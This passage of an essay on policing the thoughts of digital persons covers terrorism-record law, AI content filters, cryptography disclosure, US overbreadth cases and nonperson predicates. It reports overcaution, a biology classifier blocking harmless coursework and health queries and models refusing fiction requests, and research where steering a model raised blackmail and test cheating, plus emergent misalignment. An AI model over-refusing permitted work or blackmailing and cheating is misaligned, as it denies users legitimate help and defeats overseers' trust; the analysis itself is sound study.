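British law applies earlier, before anyone shares anything. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document that contains it. According to a European Court of Human Rights decision reproduced on lagen.nu, the House of Lords held in 2009 that the prosecution must prove that the defendant had control of the record, knew that he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose.

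The courts have narrowed the kind of information the section covers. The Court of Appeal held in *K v Regina* (2008) that a document must be likely to give practical assistance, so propaganda that merely encourages terrorism falls outside the section. Under a 2010 judgment published by The National Archives, the document must also be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". A street map, for example, is of general use, even though it would help a bomber.

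A reasonable excuse is a defence. Under section 118 of the Act, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. In 2008 the Court of Appeal treated any purpose unconnected with terrorism as an excuse, but the House of Lords rejected that a year later. Inner Temple Library's *R v G; R v J* (2009) reports that the excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that neither mental illness nor a wish to "wind up" prison officers qualified. LCCSA's *R v AY* (2010) records a more generous ruling, that the excuse could extend to intending to use the information for the lawful defence of others. Under the same ruling, the judge must leave the excuse to the jury unless plainly no jury could find it reasonable.

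Parliament amended the section in 2019. The amendment, which Better Regulation reproduces, made it an offence merely to view such material over the internet. It also expressly included journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, along with cases where the person had no reason to believe that the document contained such information. The list is not exhaustive, so a novelist could still argue that her research counts as a reasonable excuse.

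Section 58 would apply far more widely to a digital person than to a human. A human who works out a bomb design in her head has recorded nothing, so the section doesn't apply. But the section covers electronic records, and the trace of a digital person's thinking is one, so a literal reading would treat her as collecting whatever she thought about.

The carve-out also comes late in the process. In May 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate studying Islamic extremism at the University of Nottingham, and Hicham Yezza, a member of the university's staff, over an edited version of the al-Qaeda training manual. *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law* (Newman, 2008) reports that the document was freely available on the internet and that Sabir expected to be out within a couple of hours. The police held both men for six days and released them without charge.

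According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, one of Sabir's lecturers told reporters that nobody had asked Sabir or his tutors about his work before the police arrived, and that Sabir missed an exam while in custody. Another lecturer confirmed that Sabir was researching al-Qaeda. The university defended its decision and said there was no reason for the material to be part of their studies. Powerbase's *Teaching About Terrorism*, a wiki page, says that from 2009 the university had the reading lists of lecturers who taught terrorism vetted for illegal material, so the arrests also caused trouble for teachers whom nobody had accused of anything.

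The police arrested the two men under a general power to detain suspected terrorists, so the case never tested section 58. It still shows how little an excuse helps before anyone hears it. The 2019 carve-out would have given Sabir a strong defence in court, but he never got to court, and his penalty was the six days he spent in detention. Unless someone adds a later hearing, a compliance predicate would have to recognise research in the trace itself.

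### A filter that blocked biology on purpose

Courts decide few such cases and take a long time to do it. The safety filters on AI models make similar decisions at great scale. The best documented is the filter on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

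The filter consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests and answers on forbidden topics. When a classifier detects one, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A document called the classifier's constitution defines what is forbidden, and Anthropic uses it to make training examples. In the weeks before 7 August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, and health professionals get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

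Anthropic depicts the filter as a line across a spectrum that runs from clearly harmless content, through very likely harmless and dual-use content (useful for both good and harm), to clearly harmful content. At launch, the filter blocked content far into the harmless end. The August line is closer to the dual-use zone but still blocks some very likely harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic expects to keep producing false positives.

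Anthropic gives several reasons for accepting them. Its own tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities they could not find elsewhere, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. People who want to do harm know how to present a dangerous task as ordinary research. The classifier must also withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model or its filter. A margin helps because a disguised request has to differ more from the dangerous one to get through. Finally, Anthropic says that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model for weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. This last reason doesn't carry over to digital persons, because a regime that can't yet write a good predicate has no release to delay when the minds are already running.

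Blocks in the dual-use zone are harder to defend as caution, because they happen even when the classifier works as intended. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted to poison people would need many of the same steps. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside the area it was built to guard, so the count leaves out a blocked vaccine researcher, though her work is legitimate. The 85 per cent is therefore a poor measure of fairness to scientists, since it mostly describes relief for patients, students and clinicians.

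A physician who treats a poisoned patient has to reason about what the poison does and how fast, which is both clinical work and toxicology. Anthropic doesn't say which description takes precedence.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests tripped the original filter, that some sessions stopped mid-task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. The most detailed complaint comes from an anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June. The biologist says the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and objects that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims of biological risk. The biologist also doubts that a good score on one of these tests, a multiple-choice virology exam, is much evidence of danger.

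Because the risk tests were closed, the biologist examined a biology benchmark Anthropic had made available and reported several mistakes, such as a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes. The post is a polemic, and its writer concedes that some of the criticisms may be wrong. Errors in one benchmark also don't show that the risk tests are bad. But the August update answers only the complaint about coursework, not the one about inspection.

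Anthropic also doesn't publish how many harmful requests get through. It says only that it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use content. Without that number, the 85 per cent drop in fallbacks can't show whether the filter became more accurate. If Anthropic had released 85 per cent of all blocked requests at random, fallbacks would have dropped by the same amount, but 85 per cent of the blocked dangerous requests would also have gone through. The detailed rewriting makes it very likely that the real change was much better than this.

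There may be a good reason to keep a filter's miss rate private. If a filter misses 2 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs about fifty attempts on average, and he could work that out from the published rate. A society that required compliance proofs would have the same reason for secrecy. Its digital persons would then know how often the rule stopped them but not how well it prevented harm.

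The filter was better than a halt in one respect, because a fallback still produces an answer. For a digital person, the equivalent would be finishing the forbidden stretch of thought as a duller version of herself. Some historians might prefer that to a halt, but it changes the mind in order to control the thought, which is close to what Mendlow's right of mental integrity forbids.

### Attackers and defenders of encryption

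A vaccine researcher's work includes some of the same steps as a poisoner's. Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so defending a system may involve nearly all the same steps as attacking it.

This became a public dispute in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended the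 research by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them and that early discovery gives defenders time.

The statement cites Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an essay published a day earlier. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, and closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues against slowing legitimate research, because mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and adversaries would remain free to make the same discoveries.

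The government appears to have gone further than she would. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because officials feared China could steal it. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They also said the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research Americans could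 not.

One source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. That would go further than the Progressive case, in which Morland at least kept his manuscript. A digital person in the same position could be forbidden to continue her own line of thought.

Goldwasser has the better argument about thinking, and the agency has a reasonable one about timing. An attack on a cipher is dangerous only while people use the cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and once others have done the same, most of the danger will be gone, apart from old messages that someone has stored. A delay in publication can therefore protect people without a lasting ban. The human body can't be updated in the same way to resist a nerve agent. Free research with delayed disclosure therefore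 suits cryptography but may be too weak for chemistry, and a rule that suits chemistry would stop the defenders of encryption from doing their work.

A ban on such thoughts would also undermine the regime that enforced it. In the trading example, the commitment C = vG + rH fixes the amount only because nobody can feasibly calculate which multiple of G equals H. Anyone who could calculate it could make the same C stand for a different amount. Other compliance proofs rest on similar assumptions. If the predicate flagged every attempt to attack these assumptions, honest digital persons could not discover that the proofs were forgeable, but a dishonest person on an ungoverned machine could.

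### What might separate study from building

These cases suggest that a rule-maker could tell studying weapons from building them by asking whether the thought contains a complete design, whether its content is new to the world, how much operational detail it has, and what it is leading toward.

A rule that forbids only complete designs is attractive because most historians, doctors and students never have a whole design in mind. But a partial account can still be dangerous, as Warren argued about the blind alleys, and how much is missing depends on the reader. Taylor estimated the yield of the first atomic bomb from a photograph in a magazine. Copying weakens the rule further, because ten copies of a digital person could each work out a tenth of a design without breaking it until they combined their work.

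A novelty test would protect anyone who repeats what is already in the library. It would have cleared Sabir, whose manual was on the internet, and it eventually cleared Morland. But it requires an up-to-date list of everything public, and a thought could be forbidden until the information in it was published. The collation argument also weakens the test, because a new arrangement of old facts is new in some sense. The worst problem is that research is supposed to be novel, so a rule that flags new knowledge about pathogens or ciphers would stop a scientist who is about to find a vaccine or a flaw in a cipher.

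Operational detail means quantities, temperatures, sequences and whatever else a person needs to carry out a task. British courts use a version of this test when they ask whether a document gives practical assistance. The test allows political history, most journalism and nearly all ethics. But the people who protect others from weapons need the detail as much as those who use them. A vaccine researcher has to grow the pathogen, so a description of how it spreads is not enough. The historian's question about the two plants also depends on operational detail.

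A test of destination depends on who will receive the knowledge. It is the test closest to the harm, and the AI companies applied it when they gave their cryptographic findings to the government and withheld them from the public. Programmes that give verified researchers wider access rest on the same idea. The test is weak in a compliance proof because a thought in progress has no destination yet. The Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" standard was supposed to concern what would happen to the data, but Warren inferred it largely from what the article contained, so the test of destination became another test of content. Recipients can also lose control of what they hold, which is why officials worried about Chinese theft from American laboratories.

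Combining the features doesn't remove the difficulty. A rule that flags a thought when any one test does collects the false positives of every test, as Zhou's four measures of similarity did. A rule that flags a thought only when all four tests agree misses more violations. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of legitimate thoughts about weapons and catches 90 per cent of violations, and their errors are independent, this second rule flags only 0.01 per cent of the legitimate thoughts but catches only about 66 per cent of the violations.

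Real errors would not be independent, because the same unusual people fail several tests at once. The production sheet in the historian's archive is complete and full of operational detail. If nobody has published it, it is also new, and she is about to publish it in a book. Even the most lenient combination of tests flags her unless she leaves the sheet out.

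## Depicting cruelty: novelists and the line between showing and doing

The historian's production sheet is dangerous because a reader could follow it. Hardly anyone needs a novel to learn cruelty, and writing a torture scene hurts nobody, unless the imagined prisoner is himself a mind. A formal predicate for cruelty can still flag the novelist, because she uses the same words that describe real cruelty and may feel some of the same things as she writes.

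Depicting cruelty, unlike committing it, doesn't always require a victim. Dogs must fight for someone to film a real dogfight, but a novelist can describe one without harming any, even if nothing in the text shows that the fight is invented. The American philosopher John Searle argued in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) that a novelist pretends to assert things, without meaning to deceive anyone, and that no feature of a text's wording or meaning marks it as fiction. A murderer's confession and a first-person crime novel could match word for word, so a test of content alone could not distinguish them, even though their writers are doing different things.

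A test of internal states has a similar problem. In *Fearing Fictions* (1978), another American philosopher, Kendall Walton, imagined a man called Charles watching a horror film in which green slime comes towards the camera. His pulse races and he says he is terrified, but he doesn't think the slime can reach him, and he stays in his seat. Walton called this state quasi-fear, while others think it is simply fear. Either way, a test that measured only his pulse, or its equivalent in a trace, could not distinguish Charles from a man fleeing a burning cinema. A novelist who imagines how a torturer enjoys his work may likewise enter a state that resembles enjoyment.

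### The overbreadth test

American courts have detailed rules on how much harmless expression a ban may catch. Someone who challenges a law can usually object only to its effect on him. Free speech is an exception, because people who fear a broad law stay silent and never reach a court. A defendant may therefore argue on their behalf, even if the law could validly apply to him. The court strikes down the whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court added that the unconstitutional applications must be realistic and their number substantially disproportionate to the lawful ones.

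For a predicate, the test roughly compares its overbreadth, F \ V, with F ∩ V, the violations it correctly flags. In the earlier example with ten stretches of thought, the ratio was two to one. The comparison is rough because judges count an application as overbroad only if the Constitution forbids it, and the Constitution doesn't protect all harmless speech. Judges also leave out the violations that the law misses, so a law that catches few offenders can fail the test even if it catches only a modest number of innocent people.

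### The dogfighting videos

In 1999 Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create, sell or possess a depiction of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The law covered only depictions, and Congress aimed it at crush videos, in which people torture and kill small animals for viewers with a sexual fetish. State laws already banned such acts, but the videos rarely showed who had committed them.

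Robert Stevens sold videos of pit bulls fighting and hunting wild boar. Some of the fights had taken place in Japan, where they were allegedly legal. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the entire law he was convicted under was invalid.

The Court first determined that the law covered any recording in which someone intentionally maims, mutilates, tortures, wounds or kills a living animal, if the conduct was illegal where someone made, sold or possessed the recording. Wounding and killing need not be cruel, and the requirement of illegality did little to narrow the law, because many animal laws exist to protect endangered species, raise revenue or prevent accidents. Even a film of the humane slaughter of a stolen cow would have qualified. A recording of a lawful activity also became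 criminal once a seller took it to a place that banned the activity. Washington, D.C., forbade all hunting, so the law covered any magazine sold there with pictures of a hunter's kill.

The Court then compared the law's applications. Hunting magazines alone sold about $135 million worth of copies a year, while the government's own figure for crush videos was about $1 million. The Court did not have to decide whether Congress could ban crush videos, because the government did not defend a ban on hunting magazines and the law's other applications far exceeded its application to crush videos.

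The government relied mainly on the law's exception for works of serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical or artistic value. It argued that "serious" meant anything more than scant. The Court rejected that reading, partly because the government had earlier defended a jury instruction that required value "significant and of great import". Most hunting videos are entertainment, so they might not qualify. Congress had borrowed the exception from the test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973), but the Court said it had never made serious value a condition for protecting speech in general, and noted that most of what people say to one another has none.

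The same carve-out would give the novelist little protection. Her first draft of the torture scene may have no serious artistic value, even if the finished book does. Miller also requires judging the work "taken as a whole", which is impossible for a regime that checks thought in short stretches.

The government also promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. The Court replied that it would not uphold an unconstitutional law because officials promised to use it responsibly. It noted that President Clinton, on signing the law, had announced that the government would apply it only to wanton cruelty designed to appeal to a sexual interest, and that nobody claimed Stevens's videos fitted that description. A predicate is applied without even a prosecutor's discretion, so it flags everything its wording covers.

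In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito read the law more narrowly. He thought the phrase "animal cruelty" limited it to acts that anti-cruelty laws forbid, and nearly all of those laws exempt hunting. He also insisted that a challenger must show substantial overbreadth from "actual fact" rather than fanciful examples. That standard suits predicates, since rule-makers could run one on real traces and see what it flags. His narrow reading doesn't carry over to predicates, because a machine will not use a law's title to limit the meaning of "wounded".

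### The narrower law

Congress passed a replacement within eight months. In its findings, which Justia reproduces, Congress presents the ban as part of a long history of prohibiting obscene material and speech that is integral to crime. According to CustomsMobile's third-party copy of the current definitions, an animal crush video must be obscene and depict "actual conduct" in which someone purposely crushes, burns, drowns, suffocates, impales or otherwise seriously injures certain living animals. The U.S. Code (2021) exempts hunting, fishing, the slaughter of animals for food, and normal veterinary and farming practice.

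These limits answer nearly every objection in Stevens. They also protect fiction, because a drawing or a novel about the same act involves no real conduct. But a dogfighting video of the kind Stevens sold is probably not obscene, so it falls outside the ban even though real dogs fought in it.

The replacement law was soon challenged too, in a case against two people accused of making videos in which animals were killed. A federal judge in Texas dismissed those charges in 2013 because he found that the new law also reached protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed him the next year in *United States v. Richards*. It read "obscene" in Miller's sense, which limited the law to material the First Amendment does not protect. The defendants also objected that Congress had singled out one kind of obscenity. The court answered that Congress could do so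 because making these videos involves torturing and killing animals.

Congress's *Preventing Animal Cruelty and Torture Act* (2019) rewrote the section again to ban the abuse itself, twenty years after Congress first banned depictions of it. The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigned for the change, had pointed out that federal law covered the videos but not the abuse in them.

### Imagined victims

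Unlike the laws on animal cruelty, which required a living animal, a 1996 law on sexual images of children extended an existing ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including images made entirely by computer. The Supreme Court struck down this part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

The reasoning depended on how the image was made, according to the later opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had allowed states to ban sexual images of real children whether or not they were obscene. Making such an image involves abusing a child, the image records the abuse, and circulating it harms the child again. None of this applies when no child was involved. Congress could have relied on obscenity instead, but it had not limited the law to obscene images or required any judgment of a work's value.

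The Court's examples of what such a law could reach included *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is thirteen, and two then-recent and much-praised films, *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. If such a film contained one scene that fitted the definition, anyone who owned a copy could face severe punishment, whatever the merits of the rest.

The government argued that offenders could use artificial images to seduce children, and the Court answered that the state cannot ban material for adults merely because children may get hold of it. The government also argued that the images encourage abusers, but the Court found only a remote connection between the images and later crimes. The government claimed that banning artificial images would shrink the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if a computer could supply a substitute.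 The government also said that the two kinds of image were becoming hard to tell apart, which made real offenders harder to convict. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

Another part of the opinion bears directly on compliance proofs, which require every thinker to prove every thought lawful. The 1996 law let some defendants escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults. The Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in making a speaker prove that his speech was lawful, especially since someone who merely possessed an image might have no way of knowing how it was made. Defenders of compliance proofs can fairly answer that the computer makes the proof automatically, so an innocent thinker need do nothing, but that answer no longer holds when an innocent thought fails the check.

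The Court also said that "the right to think is the beginning of freedom", and that the government may not ban speech because it might lead to bad thoughts. That principle protects novelists but, like the absolute rule in human-rights law, it probably cannot settle the case of mindcrime.

### Private possession

Image generators have since made the government's last argument much stronger. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) concerned a software engineer accused of using an image generator to make realistic obscene images of children and of sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the images depicted no actual child. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor. Only the possession charge was on appeal, and on 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld its dismissal.

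The main precedent was *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish a person merely for having it at home. The Court reasoned that the government may not dictate the reading or viewing of someone "sitting alone in his own house". In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend this protection to sexual images of real children, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims, not to regulate the owner's mind. The question in *Anderegg* was whether to treat wholly artificial obscene images like ordinary obscenity or like images of real children.

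The government first argued that Stanley did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software, which involved interstate commerce. The court noted that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that Stanley protected only material depicting adults, but the court found that the decision had depended on the films being in the home, not on what they showed.

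The government's remaining arguments, about harm to real children, were the same four that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The Court had left room for evidence of a much stronger link between artificial images and abuse, but according to the Seventh Circuit, the government offered none and restated its old case. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They admitted misgivings about applying a decision from an earlier technological age, but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

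In a separate opinion, two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that artificial images now look real and that reports of them take up investigators' time. They also raised the possibility, which the government had not, that artificial images might create demand for real ones as training material, since researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, likewise argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law for the era of generative AI.

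Two pictures can be identical even if a child suffered in the making of only one, so no test of the picture alone can tell them apart, just as no test could tell apart the two copies of the historian. A trace can help because it records how a picture or scene came about. If a digital person invented the scene step by step, a predicate could in principle check that she did. If she brought it in from outside, the trace shows when it arrived but not what happened before.

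Stanley protects possession, but the Seventh Circuit left the charge of production in place. Human law can separate making a picture from keeping it. When a digital person imagines a scene, the computer produces and stores it in the same step, so a prosecutor could describe any vivid thought as production, even though it is private.

Some other countries do not follow the American line. Since 2010, English law has made it a crime to possess certain sexual images of children, including drawn and computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), upheld a ban on possession that also covered imaginary subjects, but it added an exception for material a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin explained that a ban on such material regulates expression where it borders on thought. The exception comes closer than *Stanley*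 to what the novelist needs because it protects making the material as well as keeping it.

### Machines that mistake one for the other

Classifiers have to make immediately the kinds of distinctions that took judges months or years, and researchers have measured how badly they do it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "He tortured the prisoner" uses a form of the word "torture", while "'Torture' has seven letters" mentions it. The distinction extends to quotation, as when someone repeats an insult to condemn it.

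In *HateCheck* (2021), Paul Röttger and colleagues tested four hate speech detection systems on short sentences written for the test, some of which quoted hateful remarks to denounce them. Three of the systems labelled most of these denunciations hateful. The fourth passed most of them, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything, even real hate speech.

Language models are better at reading context but still make this mistake. Kristina Gligorić and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that recent models often failed to distinguish using words from mentioning them. This led to errors in detecting misinformation and hate speech, so the systems censored people who were arguing against it. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. A similar explanation might help a predicate, although fiction is harder than quotation because a novelist can write a torturer's scene without any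 sentence that condemns him or separates his views from the author's.

In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) asked models from three companies to retell 2,000 published news articles as short stories, each from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator such as a victim, a perpetrator or a historian. The models declined 74 requests. An automatic keyword sort, which nobody checked by hand, attributed 42 of these to the companies' policies, 29 to a lack of events or information in the article, and three to neither.

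The 29 refusals for lack of material are hardly errors, because the instructions told the models to decline in such cases. The 42 policy refusals come to about 2 per cent of all requests. Claude produced 72 of the 74 refusals, the GPT model two and Gemini none. Each model received about a third of the articles, so Claude declined roughly one request in nine, and about one in sixteen on policy grounds. Whether a story went through could therefore depend on which company's model received it. Park and colleagues did not judge whether any refusal was justified, so 42 is an upper limit on the false positives among the policy refusals.

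The stories that the models did write give some support to caution. Judging models looked for changes to who had done what to whom, as when "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". Removed agents and weakened causes were six to seven times as common in stories as in summaries. About two in three of the changes that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction made him look less responsible. A retelling of real events can thus mislead people in a way that an invented torture scene cannot. But when the three authors examined eighteen cases in which the judging models had split over whether the narrator's viewpoint justified a change, they agreed unanimously on only two. There would be no settled human judgement on which to base a formal rule separating legitimate narrators from dishonest ones.

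### One set of feelings for the author and the character

Perhaps a test could ignore the text and look inside the mind for real cruelty or distress. Researchers have begun to examine something like this in language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a team at Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with characters who felt that emotion. The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each emotion.

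The patterns came from fictional characters, but they also appeared when the model was answering as itself. The fear pattern grew stronger as a user reported taking larger, more dangerous doses of a painkiller. The patterns also influenced behaviour. When the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to use blackmail in a staged test and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly.

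So the model has no separate set of patterns for fiction. The team found that the patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at that moment. While the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to the model's own situation. A predicate that flagged strong desperation would stop the model both when it was about to cheat and when it was writing a convincing hostage.

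Researchers at OpenAI found something similar in models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they identified an internal feature that controlled much of the change. In ordinary text, that feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. A monitor for this feature would help catch a corrupted model, but a villain's dialogue would probably set it off too.

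Better tests may be possible. The Anthropic team found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's. But it uses the same two representations whether the user or the model is speaking, so neither is specific to the model's own state. None of this work shows that a language model feels anything. A human emulation might keep its own emotions more distinct from those it imagines, although Charles's racing pulse suggests that the separation would be incomplete.

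### How much fiction a rule would touch

If few people wrote fiction, a society might accept these errors in order to catch real cruelty. The best public estimates of how many people write fiction with AI vary widely. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The conversations came from users of a public website who agreed to share their data, and heavy users dominated the fiction.

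*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that only about 1.4 per cent of messages from ordinary ChatGPT accounts involved writing fiction. The earlier figure counts conversations rather than messages, but most of the gap probably comes from who the users were. The lower figure is the better guide to the general public. At that rate, about 14,000 of every million messages would involve writing fiction, and only some of those would involve cruelty. Neither study measures what people imagine without writing it down. A digital person's daydreams and bad dreams would leave a trace just as a manuscript does, so a rule on cruel depictions could apply to a far larger share of their thought than either figure suggests.

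The heavy users matter because they return to the same material. Gupta and colleagues describe one person who revised a single time-travel story in more than thirty conversations, and others who requested variations on one story for months. The novelist works similarly. If a predicate wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless drafts, and its errors were independent, thirty drafts of the scene would give her a 26 per cent chance of at least one halt. But her drafts would resemble one another, so the errors would not be independent. Many novelists would finish without a flag, and a few would be halted at the same paragraph however often they rewrote it.

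## Modelling suffering: ethicists, welfare scientists and grieving minds

The more closely an ethicist models a mind to find out whether it would suffer, the more likely the model itself is to suffer. A novelist, by contrast, can write a torture scene without anyone feeling the pain.

### How a prediction acquires a victim

The argument that mindcrime is possible starts with the accuracy of models. In Arbital's example, a rough model of an aeroplane may contain only its shape, mass and engine power, while one that engineers can use has to compute how air moves over the wings. The better the predictions, the more the computation resembles a flight. Similarly, the most accurate model of a man called Fred may have to resemble his thinking. The model need not be Fred, or even human. But if thinking of that kind is enough to make someone a person, then running the model creates a person, and a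 model of an unhappy Fred may be unhappy. A good predictor also tests many hypotheses and drops those that fail, so it could create millions of unhappy people and then end their existence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described the same danger in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He considers the reply that a model is safe if it replaces details with abstractions. He answers that this would be convenient if true, and asks how anyone knows it. A part labelled "abstract" still takes part in the computation, and the whole may still be sentient.

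The argument can be challenged in two ways. A predictor might find a shortcut that works nothing like Fred, just as ancient astronomers forecast eclipses from tables of earlier ones without modelling the Moon's motion. Or resembling Fred may not be enough, because suffering may require a living body. The first objection hardly helps the ethicist, because she needs to know what Fred would feel rather than what he will say, and she can't learn that from a shortcut that leaves out whatever produces the feeling.

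Mindcrime may also occur where nobody is studying minds. Arbital notes that the most efficient program for some routine job, such as allocating memory, might be reflective enough to be a conscious person. A rule against mindcrime would then require checking the historian's routine processes as well as the ethicist's models.

### A test that must never clear a person

Yudkowsky's safeguard is the nonperson predicate, which in its 2008 version returns 1 or 0. It may return 1 for any number of harmless programs, but it returns 0 only for programs that contain no person. The wording "don't know" and "definitely not a person" comes from his later wiki entry, *Nonperson predicate* (2015).

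This approach is attractive because it requires only a way to recognise some things that certainly lack consciousness, not a full explanation of it. Several predicates can also be combined, and a model is safe if any one of them clears it. Since none ever clears a person, adding another can reduce the number of harmless models that fail without letting a person through. With Zhou's similarity measures, by contrast, each extra test increased the number of flags.

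A predicate that cleared only rocks would never wrongly clear a person, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky wanted his test to clear enough computations to build a capable AI, including adequate models of the people around it. The ethicist would need it to clear models detailed enough to teach her something about suffering.

Arbital gives three reasons to expect trouble. First, philosophers disagree unusually widely about which programs are conscious. Second, no predicate can clear a whole class of programs that can carry out any computation, because some programs in that class are people. Even a simulation of gravity would be unsafe to clear permanently if enough orbiting bodies could encode a computer. Third, a capable mind forbidden to use the obvious way of modelling people will look for the next best way, which is likely to be a loophole that nobody foresaw.

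Proof that no part of a computation suffers does not rule out suffering in the whole. One transistor is not a computer, but about 3,500 of them made up the processor in some early home computers. A regime that issued a separate proof for each process in the ethicist's machine could approve every process even if together they formed a mind that suffers.

The test must also avoid causing suffering. If it runs the ethicist's model to see whether the model shows distress, any suffering has already happened by the time the answer arrives. Analysing the program without running it is safer, but a sufficiently elaborate analysis might itself contain a mind. Someone would therefore have to check the test before using it, and then check that check, until they reached a checker so simple that nobody could take it for a mind. Necula and Lee's arrangement would help, since the ethicist could supply a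 formal proof that her model is harmless and a very simple program could check it. But the search for that proof is also a computation that might contain a mind, and it would need a definition of a person, which nobody has yet written.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley looked for a safeguard that doesn't require a theory of consciousness. Their proposal, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, permits an advanced digital mind only if people can infer its experiences from those of a human.

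The access stage uses a functional connectedness test. A digital mind passes if a series of small changes could in principle turn it into some possible, normally functioning human without altering its detailed functional organisation at any step. Each change may replace no more than a tenth of the system. "Normally functioning" means a conscious, rational adult with no cognitive impairment or psychiatric disorder, and no drug or technology affecting their mind.

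The test rests on David Chalmers's dancing qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Imagine a woman looking at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. Suppose that with all the chips in place she would see green. At some point, a single small replacement must produce a noticeable shift in colour. The surgeons could install a switch that flips between the versions of her brain before and after that replacement. Her experience would dance between the two colours, but since her functional organisation never changed, she would keep saying and believing that nothing had happened. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss this change. They conclude that if the digital mind at the end of the series is conscious at all, its experiences resemble the human's.

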